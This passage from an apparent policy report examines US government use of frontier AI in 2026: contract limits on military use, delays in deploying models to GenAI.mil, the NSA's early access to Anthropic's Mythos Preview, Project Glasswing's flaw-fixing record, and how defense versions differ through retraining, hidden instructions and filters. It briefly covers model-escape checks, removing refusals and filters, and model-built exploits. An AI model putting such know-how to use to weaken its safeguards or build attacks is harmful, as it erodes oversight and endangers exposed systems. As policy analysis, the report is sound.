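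The security argument is stronger against limits that a company can enforce technically. Anthropic's exclusions were written terms without technical enforcement. The version of Claude on military systems recorded risk scores that the company couldn't see, and it had no safeguard that could block a request. Such limits can hardly stop an operation, but they depend on the Pentagon's good faith. OpenAI's classifiers might block a prohibited request, which makes its limits more effective but also gives the company more of the technical power that the Pentagon said it feared. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits any large model, and in California the government conceded that Anthropic's was no riskier than the others.

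NSPM-11 turned the government's objection into policy. Agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. A narrower reading is possible, because a company that declines a term once, before signing, has not obviously shown a repeated pattern. But few companies would want to risk their contracts on that reading.

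The clause on capability may also be a problem for OpenAI, because a company that runs and updates its own classifiers seems to have some capability to prevent use. Unless the Pentagon took control of the classifiers, or decided that blocking a prohibited request doesn't count as preventing use, the strict wording of NSPM-11 would rule out the safeguard that OpenAI presents as better than a usage policy.

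### Why company limits are a poor substitute for public ones

Some critics of the Pentagon don't want to depend on the companies either. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" when AI developers judge risks with life-or-death consequences. She was talking about the companies' risk forecasts, but the objection applies equally to a company deciding which military uses are too dangerous, because the people who would suffer from a mistake have no part in the decision.

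The companies' record supports her. OpenAI and Google both abandoned their earlier limits without a public vote. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions during negotiations with the Pentagon. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the companies' close involvement in the Pentagon's AI work "casts some doubt" on the limits they advertise.

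Khlaaf and Hegseth agree that a company should not make the final decision. Hegseth would leave it to the military under existing law, while Khlaaf wants independent assessment of the risks. Relying on existing rules is a problem because the government has recently removed some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, reports in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum practices for managing risk.

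NSPM-11 still bars unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for following privacy rules, but EPIC objects that it contains no comparable framework. The memorandum also refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the law protects noncitizens in the United States as well. Because there are fewer public rules, the companies' terms matter more, but NSPM-11 also makes those terms harder to keep.

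The fate of the Biden framework also shows why a limit that an administration can't waive has to be in a statute. One president's administration wrote the framework and the next president rescinded it, with no vote in Congress. Congress could still repeal a statute, but it would have to do so openly. The statute would also need to give assessors security clearances, access to records of how agencies use the models, and a right to report to Congress. Otherwise the public would have only the executive's word that it was complying.

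Congress may take years to pass such a law, or may never pass one, and until then a contractual ban may be the only limit stricter than existing law. Wanting a statute is therefore no reason to oppose Anthropic's exclusions or OpenAI's March 2 language. But a statute would address the government's objections much better than either contract does, because elected officials would set the limit and it would apply to every supplier, so commanders would not have to learn different rules for each model.

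## Whether government users get models before the public

Most government users get a new model after the public does. In late April 2026 the Pentagon's main AI platform added a Google model that commercial customers had been using for eight weeks. The clearest exception is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the NSA was using at least 51 days before the public could use any model of its class. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking capabilities.

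A lead means government users had the model first, and a lag means the public had it first. Anthropic never released a Mythos model to everyone, so the gaps for Mythos are measured from the release of Fable, the version with stronger safeguards.

| Model | General release | First known government use | Network or service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government (launch version) | Depends on version | December 9, 2025 | GenAI.mil | Unclear |
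| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Late April 2026 | GenAI.mil | Lag, about 56 days |
| ChatGPT Mil (version not named) | Depends on version | August 31, 2026 | GenAI.mil | Lag, 53 days if GPT-5.6 |
| Grok for Government (version not named) | Depends on version | August 31, 2026 | GenAI.mil | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 9, 2026 | July 10, 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise for federal agencies | Lag, 1 day |
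| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | July 9, 2026 | August 24, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Lag, 46 days |
| Mythos Preview | Never (Fable 5: June 9, 2026) | By April 19, 2026 | NSA, network not public | Lead, at least 51 days |
| Mythos 5 | Never (Fable 5: June 9, 2026) | By June 23, 2026 | NSA, network not public | Unclear |
| Mythos 5.2 | Never (Fable 5.2: November 9, 2026) | November 30, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Lag, 21 days |
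| Claude Gov | Never | By June 2025 | Classified | No public release to compare |
| Models under the May 2026 agreements | Various | Not public | Classified, levels 6 and 7 | Unknown |

### GenAI.mil from Gemini to Grok

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as the only assistant. Google Cloud (2025) announced that the rollout would cover 3 million civilian and military personnel. That day, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their computers, and some had not heard of the platform before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By the end of August 2026, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users.

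A person familiar with the uses of ChatGPT Mil, the military's version of ChatGPT, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and much of it is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Tucker that they didn't want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat. Getting a model late therefore makes the Pentagon's work on GenAI.mil somewhat less efficient, but probably doesn't determine the outcome of a battle.

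At launch, Google and the Pentagon announced a product, Gemini for Government, rather than a particular model. The first upgrade with clear dates was Gemini 3.1 Pro, in late April. Karen Dahut, head of Google's public sector business, said GenAI.mil users were getting it "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers" (Nextgov/FCW, *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026).

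The other two assistants came much later than planned. OpenAI announced its project on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). On June 16 an OpenAI manager, Mohammed Husain, predicted a launch in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). ChatGPT Mil went live on August 31, about eight weeks after the predicted date and 203 days after the announcement.

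Grok took even longer. The Pentagon agreed in December 2025 to add it to GenAI.mil and aimed to do so in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. It arrived on the same day as ChatGPT Mil, more than a year after xAI won its original Pentagon contract, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) reported.

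The Department of War's announcements of these two products don't name model versions, so the age of the models is unclear. The ChatGPT Mil announcement describes features such as file handling and projects, and the Grok for Government announcement lists three reasoning modes (Auto, Fast and Expert). If ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.6, the model was 53 days old that day.

### What causes the delays

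Engineers have to build a separate environment for a new assistant before military staff can use it. A defense official told Tucker that this is because controlled unclassified information can't go on a commercial model. The engineers have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. A former official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, builds the environment, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape.

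Civilian agencies can get new models much faster through a service that is already approved. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, approves cloud services for the federal government. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise had been approved through a newer route that relies more on automated checks and continuing monitoring. When GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, federal customers had it the next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). The approval covers the service rather than a single model, so OpenAI could add the new models to a product agencies were already allowed to use. Agencies' own arrangements can still add time, and staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got the models in late July.

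Comparing one day with 203 days exaggerates the difference between civilian agencies and the military, because the first figure is for an update and the second is for a new service. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fairer comparison because GenAI.mil already offered Gemini. That update took eight weeks, perhaps partly because the NSA's second check, on whether a model could escape, depends on the model as well as its environment. A more capable model might need a new check even in an environment that had already passed.

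Separate hardware is another cause of delay. Some cloud companies keep government work in physically separate data centers, where they have to install each new model and find enough chips to run it. Google runs government work on its commercial cloud and uses software to keep it separate from other customers' work. Dahut told Nextgov/FCW that this lets Google get its products accredited faster than competitors. She was promoting her company's product, but Gemini did reach GenAI.mil almost nine months before ChatGPT and Grok.

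Which models an agency can use, and when, depends on the host. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the two models became available on August 24 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government and regulated work. The announcement did not include Sol, which Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes as the most powerful of the three models. An agency that used OpenAI's own service could have had Sol from July 10, more than six weeks before GovCloud offered the two weaker models.

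The same thing had happened with earlier versions. When GPT-5.4 reached GovCloud in early June, OpenAI had been offering GPT-5.5 to agencies through its FedRAMP service since April, although Nextgov/FCW described GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's latest model.

Contract terms kept Claude off GenAI.mil. In December 2025 officials said Claude would soon join the platform, but a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons ended that plan, Vincent reported. Security checks are an unlikely explanation, because Claude was already running on classified networks, where the requirements are stricter. The dispute has delayed access for the Pentagon's three million personnel longer than any technical problem has, and the delay has no scheduled end.

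None of these causes clearly explains Grok's delay. The Pentagon and xAI had signed an agreement for the platform in December, so the lack of a deal was not the obstacle, and the announcements contain no other explanation.

### The record against the 30-day target

In January 2026 Hegseth set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best-documented case on GenAI.mil, was deployed about 26 days past that deadline. ChatGPT Mil was 23 days late if it launched with GPT-5.6, and later still if it launched with an older model. Whether Grok met the goal depends on which version was deployed, which the Pentagon didn't specify.

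Officials could argue that Gemini came closer to meeting the target. Users had been trying a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro for several weeks before the April announcement. If some military staff had the preview by late March, the Pentagon may have met the target for them, because Hegseth's memo doesn't specify how many people must have a model before it counts as deployed. But a preview for a small group would do little for everyone else.

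The difference between a 30-day lag and an eight-week lag matters more if developers release models often. With a release every four months, the military would have the newest model three-quarters of the time under a 30-day lag, but just over half the time under an eight-week lag.

The 30-day target is probably achievable for unclassified work. Federal customers got GPT-5.6 in one day, and their service is also approved for controlled unclassified information. GenAI.mil operates at Impact Level 5, which requires stronger protection, so one day may be unrealistic there. But 30 days would be impossible only if the extra protection added a month of work to every update, and it isn't obvious why it would once the platform exists.

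GenAI.mil also remained limited to unclassified work in mid-2026. Hegseth's memo describes the platform as serving all classification levels, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in summer 2026 that "we're looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels", according to ExecutiveGov.

### The NSA's lead with Mythos Preview

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 19, 2026, two sources told Mitchell, and one of them said its use was spreading within the Pentagon. The public got its first model of that class on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The NSA therefore had a model of this class at least 51 days before the public did.

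One could also argue for a longer count. The export controls forced Anthropic to shut Fable off on June 12, and the public didn't get it back until July 1, 73 days after April 19. Fable's safeguards are also meant to prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it, so if only hacking skill without those safeguards counts, the public has never caught up.

The NSA was one of around 40 organizations that got Mythos Preview from Anthropic before the public did. Mitchell reported that the others were mostly using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. British intelligence also had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the NSA got the model before Anthropic's corporate partners, so its access was early only relative to the public.

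Other American agencies lagged behind those companies in getting access. The White House was still negotiating with Anthropic on April 16 over the use of Mythos in the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Five days later, Mitchell reported that CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, did not have the model. Anthropic had briefed CISA on its capabilities, and the Commerce Department's center was reportedly testing it. The administration had spent a year cutting CISA's capacity, but it was unclear whether turmoil at the agency explained the delay. If early access is supposed to help defenders, it was strange that the agency that also breaks into foreign networks had the model while the main civilian defender did not.

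### Why restricted models produce leads

The NSA had access to the model before the public because Anthropic held back a general release over the danger of misuse. Axios reported that Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards good enough for such a release. Selected partners could use the model while the company developed better safeguards. A lead of this kind lasts about as long as that work takes, regardless of how quickly the government buys software.

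In spring 2026, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to roughly 70 more companies, when around 50 organizations had it, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials were concerned about the security risk and also about computing power, because they believed Anthropic had less of it than its competitors. With more customers, the government would presumably have faced more competition for the same servers.

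But the government can also interrupt its own access. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 after the June restrictions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). According to GovConWire, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use the model again a few days later but did not say how many or how it had chosen them. It is therefore unclear whether the affected NSA offices were among the first to regain access.

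GPT-5.6 Sol was also restricted for 13 days because of its cyber capabilities, but there is no good evidence that an agency used it for its own work during that time. OpenAI described its dealings with the government only as "engagement", which may have meant testing. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company also thought Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. That judgment made a long restriction harder to justify.

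The public can use a routine assistant on launch day, while government users wait for approvals and hosting. When a developer restricts a cyber model, the agencies it selects get access before the public. The evidence for this early access comes almost entirely from Mythos Preview, so it is too thin to show that agencies usually get dangerous models weeks early.

### The restricted models of autumn 2026

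By autumn, Anthropic no longer needed months between giving a model to partners and offering a safer version to everyone. On November 9 it released both versions of its newest model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone could use Fable 5.2, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with weaker safeguards. Approved organizations therefore did not get the model earlier than the public.

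Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on November 30 that government security teams on AWS GovCloud could apply for Mythos 5.2, the first Mythos model on that cloud. US citizens operate GovCloud's infrastructure, and it is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on data covered by ITAR, the American rules on exporting military technology. Teams that needed those protections had to wait for the most restricted model of the autumn until three weeks after the public got Fable 5.2.

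An agency without such data could perhaps have applied through the ordinary commercial route on November 9. There is no public evidence that any agency used Mythos 5.2 before that date, or that one agency got it before the others. The same is true of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to vetted partners in September. It is unclear whether military teams may apply, because the Pentagon's supply chain designation of Anthropic was still in effect in November. The designation might not bar them, since the NSA used Mythos Preview despite an earlier version of the same dispute.

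OpenAI says that, under an agreement that took effect on October 1, it will approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, its model for cyber defenders, and charge them half the normal commercial price. But the agreement's published terms on Daybreak Blue don't guarantee that agencies will get new versions before other approved customers.

### What classified programs could hide

The public record is much less complete for classified networks. Claude Gov was in use by June 2025, but Anthropic never released it generally, so there is no public release date to compare. The eight companies with agreements announced in May 2026 were to put their products on networks at levels 6 and 7. Neither those announcements nor OpenAI's agreement of February 27 says when analysts on a secret network first used a particular model. The date of a contract doesn't establish this, as the long delay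 in adding Grok to GenAI.mil showed.

An agency might have received an unreleased model without the public knowing, either under the voluntary program in Executive Order 14409 or under one of the contract provisions that the government blacked out. The NSA's use of Mythos Preview shows that a developer can supply a model to an agency without announcing it. Anthropic had named only 12 of the roughly 40 organizations with access, and the NSA was not among those 12. The public learned of the NSA's access from anonymous sources.

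Secrecy could also hide delays, because analysts on an isolated network might be using a version that the public stopped using months ago. Publishing the model version and the date of first use would let people check whether these networks meet the 30-day target, though the government might object that adversaries would learn something about its capabilities even from this.

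## Whether a head start protects the defenders

The argument for government-first access depends on defenders who get a powerful model early repairing their systems before attackers have a comparable one. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for testing this, because Anthropic gave it to defenders in April 2026 and publishes counts of the flaws the model finds. The results vary a lot. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, while open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, have fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

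### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

An exploit is a working method of attacking a system through a vulnerability. Earlier Claude models could find vulnerabilities but almost never built an exploit on their own. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also had Mythos Preview work overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026), this skill was one of the main reasons for the model's limited release.

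Searching for flaws was also cheap. The researchers put a program on an isolated machine and told the model to find a vulnerability in the program. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, and another copy checked their reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000, which a criminal group could afford as easily as a software company could. The runs found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that lets a stranger crash a machine by connecting to it.

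Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can check new code before they ship it. They cite the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random input until it crashes, as a precedent. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defense. The researchers also think attackers might gain more at first if developers release the models carelessly.

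Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and found it stronger than its predecessors but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. By late May the model had completed both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders the model through Project Glasswing. Its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The total of roughly 50 is somewhat higher than the "around 40" in early press reports. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

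On June 2, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries were joining Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimates that for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Hospitals' suppliers and water companies therefore started about eight weeks after the large technology firms, although they probably needed the head start more.

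In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader program with three levels of access. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the company tested the levels on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 simulated hacking tasks. Safeguards blocked 46 of the tasks at the level meant for defensive work and none at the next level up, which is for teams that carry out authorized attacks on their own or clients' systems. A developer can therefore give defenders much of the help they need without giving them all a tool for attacks, which makes it easier to give more of them early access.

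### What defenders found and fixed

Mozilla is the clearest success. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. While working with the public Opus 4.6, Mozilla had already built a system for sorting, assigning and tracking flaws found by AI, so it could switch to Mythos Preview as soon as the model arrived.

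Firefox has several layers of defense, and Mozilla explains that an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through them, so the 271 fixes did not prevent 271 attacks. Mozilla doesn't check whether each flaw is exploitable in practice, because it would rather spend the time fixing more flaws.

Anthropic's scan of open-source software has gone much more slowly. When the company opened its public dashboard in May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, the dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 known patches (Anthropic, 2026). The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by then, but most had not reached a maintainer because people have to check them first. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376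 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. Its author, Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and compares them with all 37,966 candidates. That comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them. The ledger also withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain why Garrity's count is much lower than the dashboard's. But even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers have patched only 12% of what it reported.

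Early access to a model helps maintainers much less if sorting through its poor reports takes time they need for repairs. Anthropic now sends some findings unchecked to maintainers who ask for everything. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, Stenberg rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as still awaiting assessment. Garrity takes this as a reason to doubt the 94% figure, but the two results could both be right, because the 94% figure covers findings that outside firms had reviewed and counts real flaws that somebody had already reported.

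Glasswing's partners found far more flaws, at least 129,000 verified between April and July by Anthropic's count, which comes from a survey of only some partners. There is no matching public count of repairs. Partners probably repair faster than volunteers do, because they are fixing their own code. Anthropic's May 22 update on the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that business customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on the November dashboard, even though the customers used a weaker model. Their flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that staff and control over the code matter more to repairs than which model found the flaw.

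### How repair speed changes the value of a head start

How much a head start helps depends heavily on how fast defenders fix flaws. For illustration, suppose they learn of all their flaws on the first day and fix half of the remaining ones every 45 days. They will have fixed 37% after 30 days and 75% after 90. In general, if defenders fix half the remaining flaws every *h* days, the share fixed after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

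| Days to fix half the remaining flaws | Fixed after 30 days | Fixed after 90 days | Fixed after 180 days | Fixed after 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 45 | 37% | 75% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 90 | 21% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 225 | 9% | 24% | 43% | 68% |

A defender who fixes half the remaining flaws every 15 days will fix 75% of them in 30 days, while one who takes 90 days to fix each half will need six months. Hiring more engineers can therefore do as much good as a longer head start. The calculation leaves out the time needed to confirm and report flaws. If that takes 30 days, a 30-day head start ends before any repairs begin, and a defender who fixes half the remaining flaws every 45 days will fix 60% of them during a 90-day head start instead of 75%.

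In practice, maintainers of open-source software seem to patch flaws slowly. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slowest ones. As a rough check using the dashboard, if all 629 patches known by November 2 were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched 39% of those flaws in 164 days or more. At that rate, fixing half of them would take at least about 225 days.

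That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without a full check, so some of them needed no patch. The estimate also misses some patches that maintainers release quietly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings turned out to duplicate its other findings. But the true figure would have to be several times better for a 30-day head start to help this software much.

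Patches also take time to install. In October, Moody's found that organizations typically take three months to patch even vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to a headline in the magazine that published Poireault's article.

A published patch can help attackers until it is installed, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported Anthropic's test of how quickly Mythos Preview could turn patches into exploits. Given patches for 21 flaws in the core of Windows, the model produced its first demonstration in 31 minutes and eventually built eight distinct exploits. The slowest took 5.7 hours, and they cost about $2,000 each. The same work used to take weeks. So defenders benefit most if they write and install patches before attackers have a comparable model. If attackers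 get one before the patches are installed, they can use each new patch to target any machine that hasn't been updated.

### How soon attackers catch up

The relevant head start is the time between defenders' first use of a model and attackers' first use of a comparable one. That can be much longer than the 30 days in the White House order. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. With a lead of that length, even the slowest defenders in the table would have fixed about half or more of their flaws.

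The lead may have been much shorter. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), skeptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. Axios reported that some open-source models were also finding bugs at a similar level by early June.

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, though, and Anthropic worried most about the ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Defenders' lead in finding flaws may therefore have lasted weeks, while their lead in exploiting them lasted months. The lead in finding flaws matters more for repairs than it seems, because a skilled human attacker who learns of a flaw from an open model can still write the exploit by hand.

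Generally available models helped researchers find the flaws that came to light in October 2026 in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. Because access to these models was not restricted, anyone else could have run the same search, and the maintainers had to release fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. The defenders' only advantage was that the researchers told the maintainers first and that attackers had not yet looked in the right place.

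Ordinary disclosure practice gives defenders this kind of head start. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or around 45 days after a patch is available if that comes sooner. This gives maintainers time without anyone holding back a model. The head start lasts only until someone else finds the same flaw, which becomes more likely as more people use capable models. The PHP case therefore supports both sides of the argument. Public models let more people look for flaws and report them, but they also leave maintainers less time to fix them. Website owners have to update quickly whoever finds the flaw.

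### What the government did with early access

Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April that the NSA had access to the model, but it was unclear what the agency was using it for. Some government use was clearly defensive. Constantin's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified systems and that it found weaknesses within hours. The account comes from one unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press, and the official didn't claim that the model had exploited the weaknesses that quickly. If the account is right, it is good evidence that classified networks needed the search. There is no public information on how long the repairs took.

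CISA's lack of access to Mythos in April mattered because security teams at banks and power plants often rely on the agency to share warnings and help them decide what to fix first, as Axios noted in *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, so it might have struggled to use the model even with access. Many large companies had direct access, but a small water utility had neither the model nor a well-staffed agency to pass on what others had found.

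British intelligence may have had only testing access, because it got the model through the AI Security Institute, whose job is to evaluate models.

By June, the NSA had reportedly begun exploring offensive operations with Mythos, after starting with its own systems and then testing Microsoft's, according to Curry's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. About six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) cautioned that it was unconfirmed whether the agency had used Mythos in an offensive mission. According to a summary by SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, the agency was also looking for weaknesses in adversaries' networks by August, and one former senior official likened giving up Mythos to unilateral disarmament.

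### Why attack and defense compete for the same flaw

The Microsoft tests show why these uses conflict. Suppose the model finds an unknown flaw in Windows. American hospitals run Windows, and so do government offices in countries the NSA spies on. If the agency reports the flaw, Microsoft will send the same patch to all its customers, which protects the hospitals and closes a way into the foreign offices. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can use the flaw for spying, but the hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

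The agency can't easily protect only its own side. It could quietly block the attack on military networks, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature, but telling thousands of hospitals to do the same would reveal where the flaw is.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh whether to disclose a newly found flaw or withhold it. Individual decisions are normally secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws found with Mythos the NSA has reported to software makers.

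Better models should make it less attractive to keep a flaw secret, because a rival with a similar model may find it too. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of finding a particular flaw, or 46% over a year. If a new model raises the monthly chance to 20%, the yearly chance rises to 93%. A flaw that was likely to stay secret for a year now probably won't, which strengthens the case for reporting it. But an intelligence agency could instead decide to exploit the flaw quickly, before it stops working. That would leave the hospitals worse off than if there had been no head start, because the public would have waited for the model and the flaw would still be open.

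### What would show that a head start reduced harm

VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's researchers and models and found that attackers have exploited only two of them. Garrity reads this as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers. But attackers would also rarely exploit the flaws if a head start had let defenders repair them in time, and the figure doesn't show which explanation is right. It also leaves out attacks that nobody has detected.

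Researchers could better judge whether a head start protects defenders if they knew, for each flaw, when a defender found it, when the software's maker heard about it, when a patch came out, how quickly users installed the patch, and when the first attack occurred. Anthropic's dashboard covers some of the early steps for open-source software, but it counts a flaw as patched as soon as the maintainer releases a patch, whether or not anyone has installed it.

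Researchers could estimate what attackers would have found by searching the unrepaired April 2026 versions of Firefox and other programs with the best open-weight model available six months later. If that model found 60% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, defenders would have used the head start to close many holes that attackers were about to discover, whereas a result of 2% would mean that most of the repairs were less urgent than they looked. The training data of a model released after April might include information about the patches, so the researchers would need to rule that out.

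Researchers can't tell whether closing security holes prevented attacks unless they compare similar organizations with and without early access. Glasswing's expansion allows a partial comparison, because about 50 organizations got the model in April and about 150 had to wait until June or later. The first group included some of the best-defended companies in the world, so comparing only the number of break-ins would make the program look more effective than it is. Comparing each organization's record before and after it got the model would help, as would comparing members with applicants that narrowly missed the first round.

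None of this would reveal what the NSA did with its access. To find that out, Congress would need the agency to disclose how many flaws it has found with Mythos, how many it has reported to the software's makers, and how many days it took to report them. These figures would reveal very little about any particular operation.

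## How models made for defense users differ from public ones

A defense agency's model may behave differently from the public one, regardless of which was released first. The most fully documented public example is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse fewer requests involving classified material. Other products with military names may use the same model as the public version, because a developer can change a product for a customer without retraining the model.

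### Where a developer can make changes

In further training, the developer runs a finished model on new examples, such as intelligence reports paired with good summaries, and adjusts its weights until its answers resemble the examples. This can add a dialect or a document format, or make the model answer questions it used to refuse. Every copy of the adjusted weights includes the change, and users can't switch it off. Someone with access to both the custom and public models could find large differences by asking each the same few hundred questions, but could easily miss a change that appears only in rare situations. Everyone else has to rely on the developer's description.

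The Intercept reported that all four Pentagon contracts of July 2025 provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That could mean further training or just better instructions and software around an unchanged model, so the phrase doesn't prove that all four companies retrained a model for the military.

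Standing instructions are text that the developer or the agency places ahead of every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Either might write, for example, that the users are cleared officers and that questions about weapons are routine. New instructions take effect at once and are easy to undo. They have less effect than training, since a model trained to refuse something may keep refusing it whatever the instructions are. The agency's administrators can read the instructions if they write them or the developer shares them. Ordinary users may notice odd behavior but can't tell from the answers whether instructions or training caused it.

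Filters are programs separate from the model that check questions and answers and can block them. Anthropic built one for nuclear weapons content with help from government experts. It flagged test questions from the company's own staff, who didn't know it was running. Removing a filter lets more requests through without changing the model. Outsiders can sometimes spot a filter because the reply is blank, while a model's own refusal usually includes an explanation.

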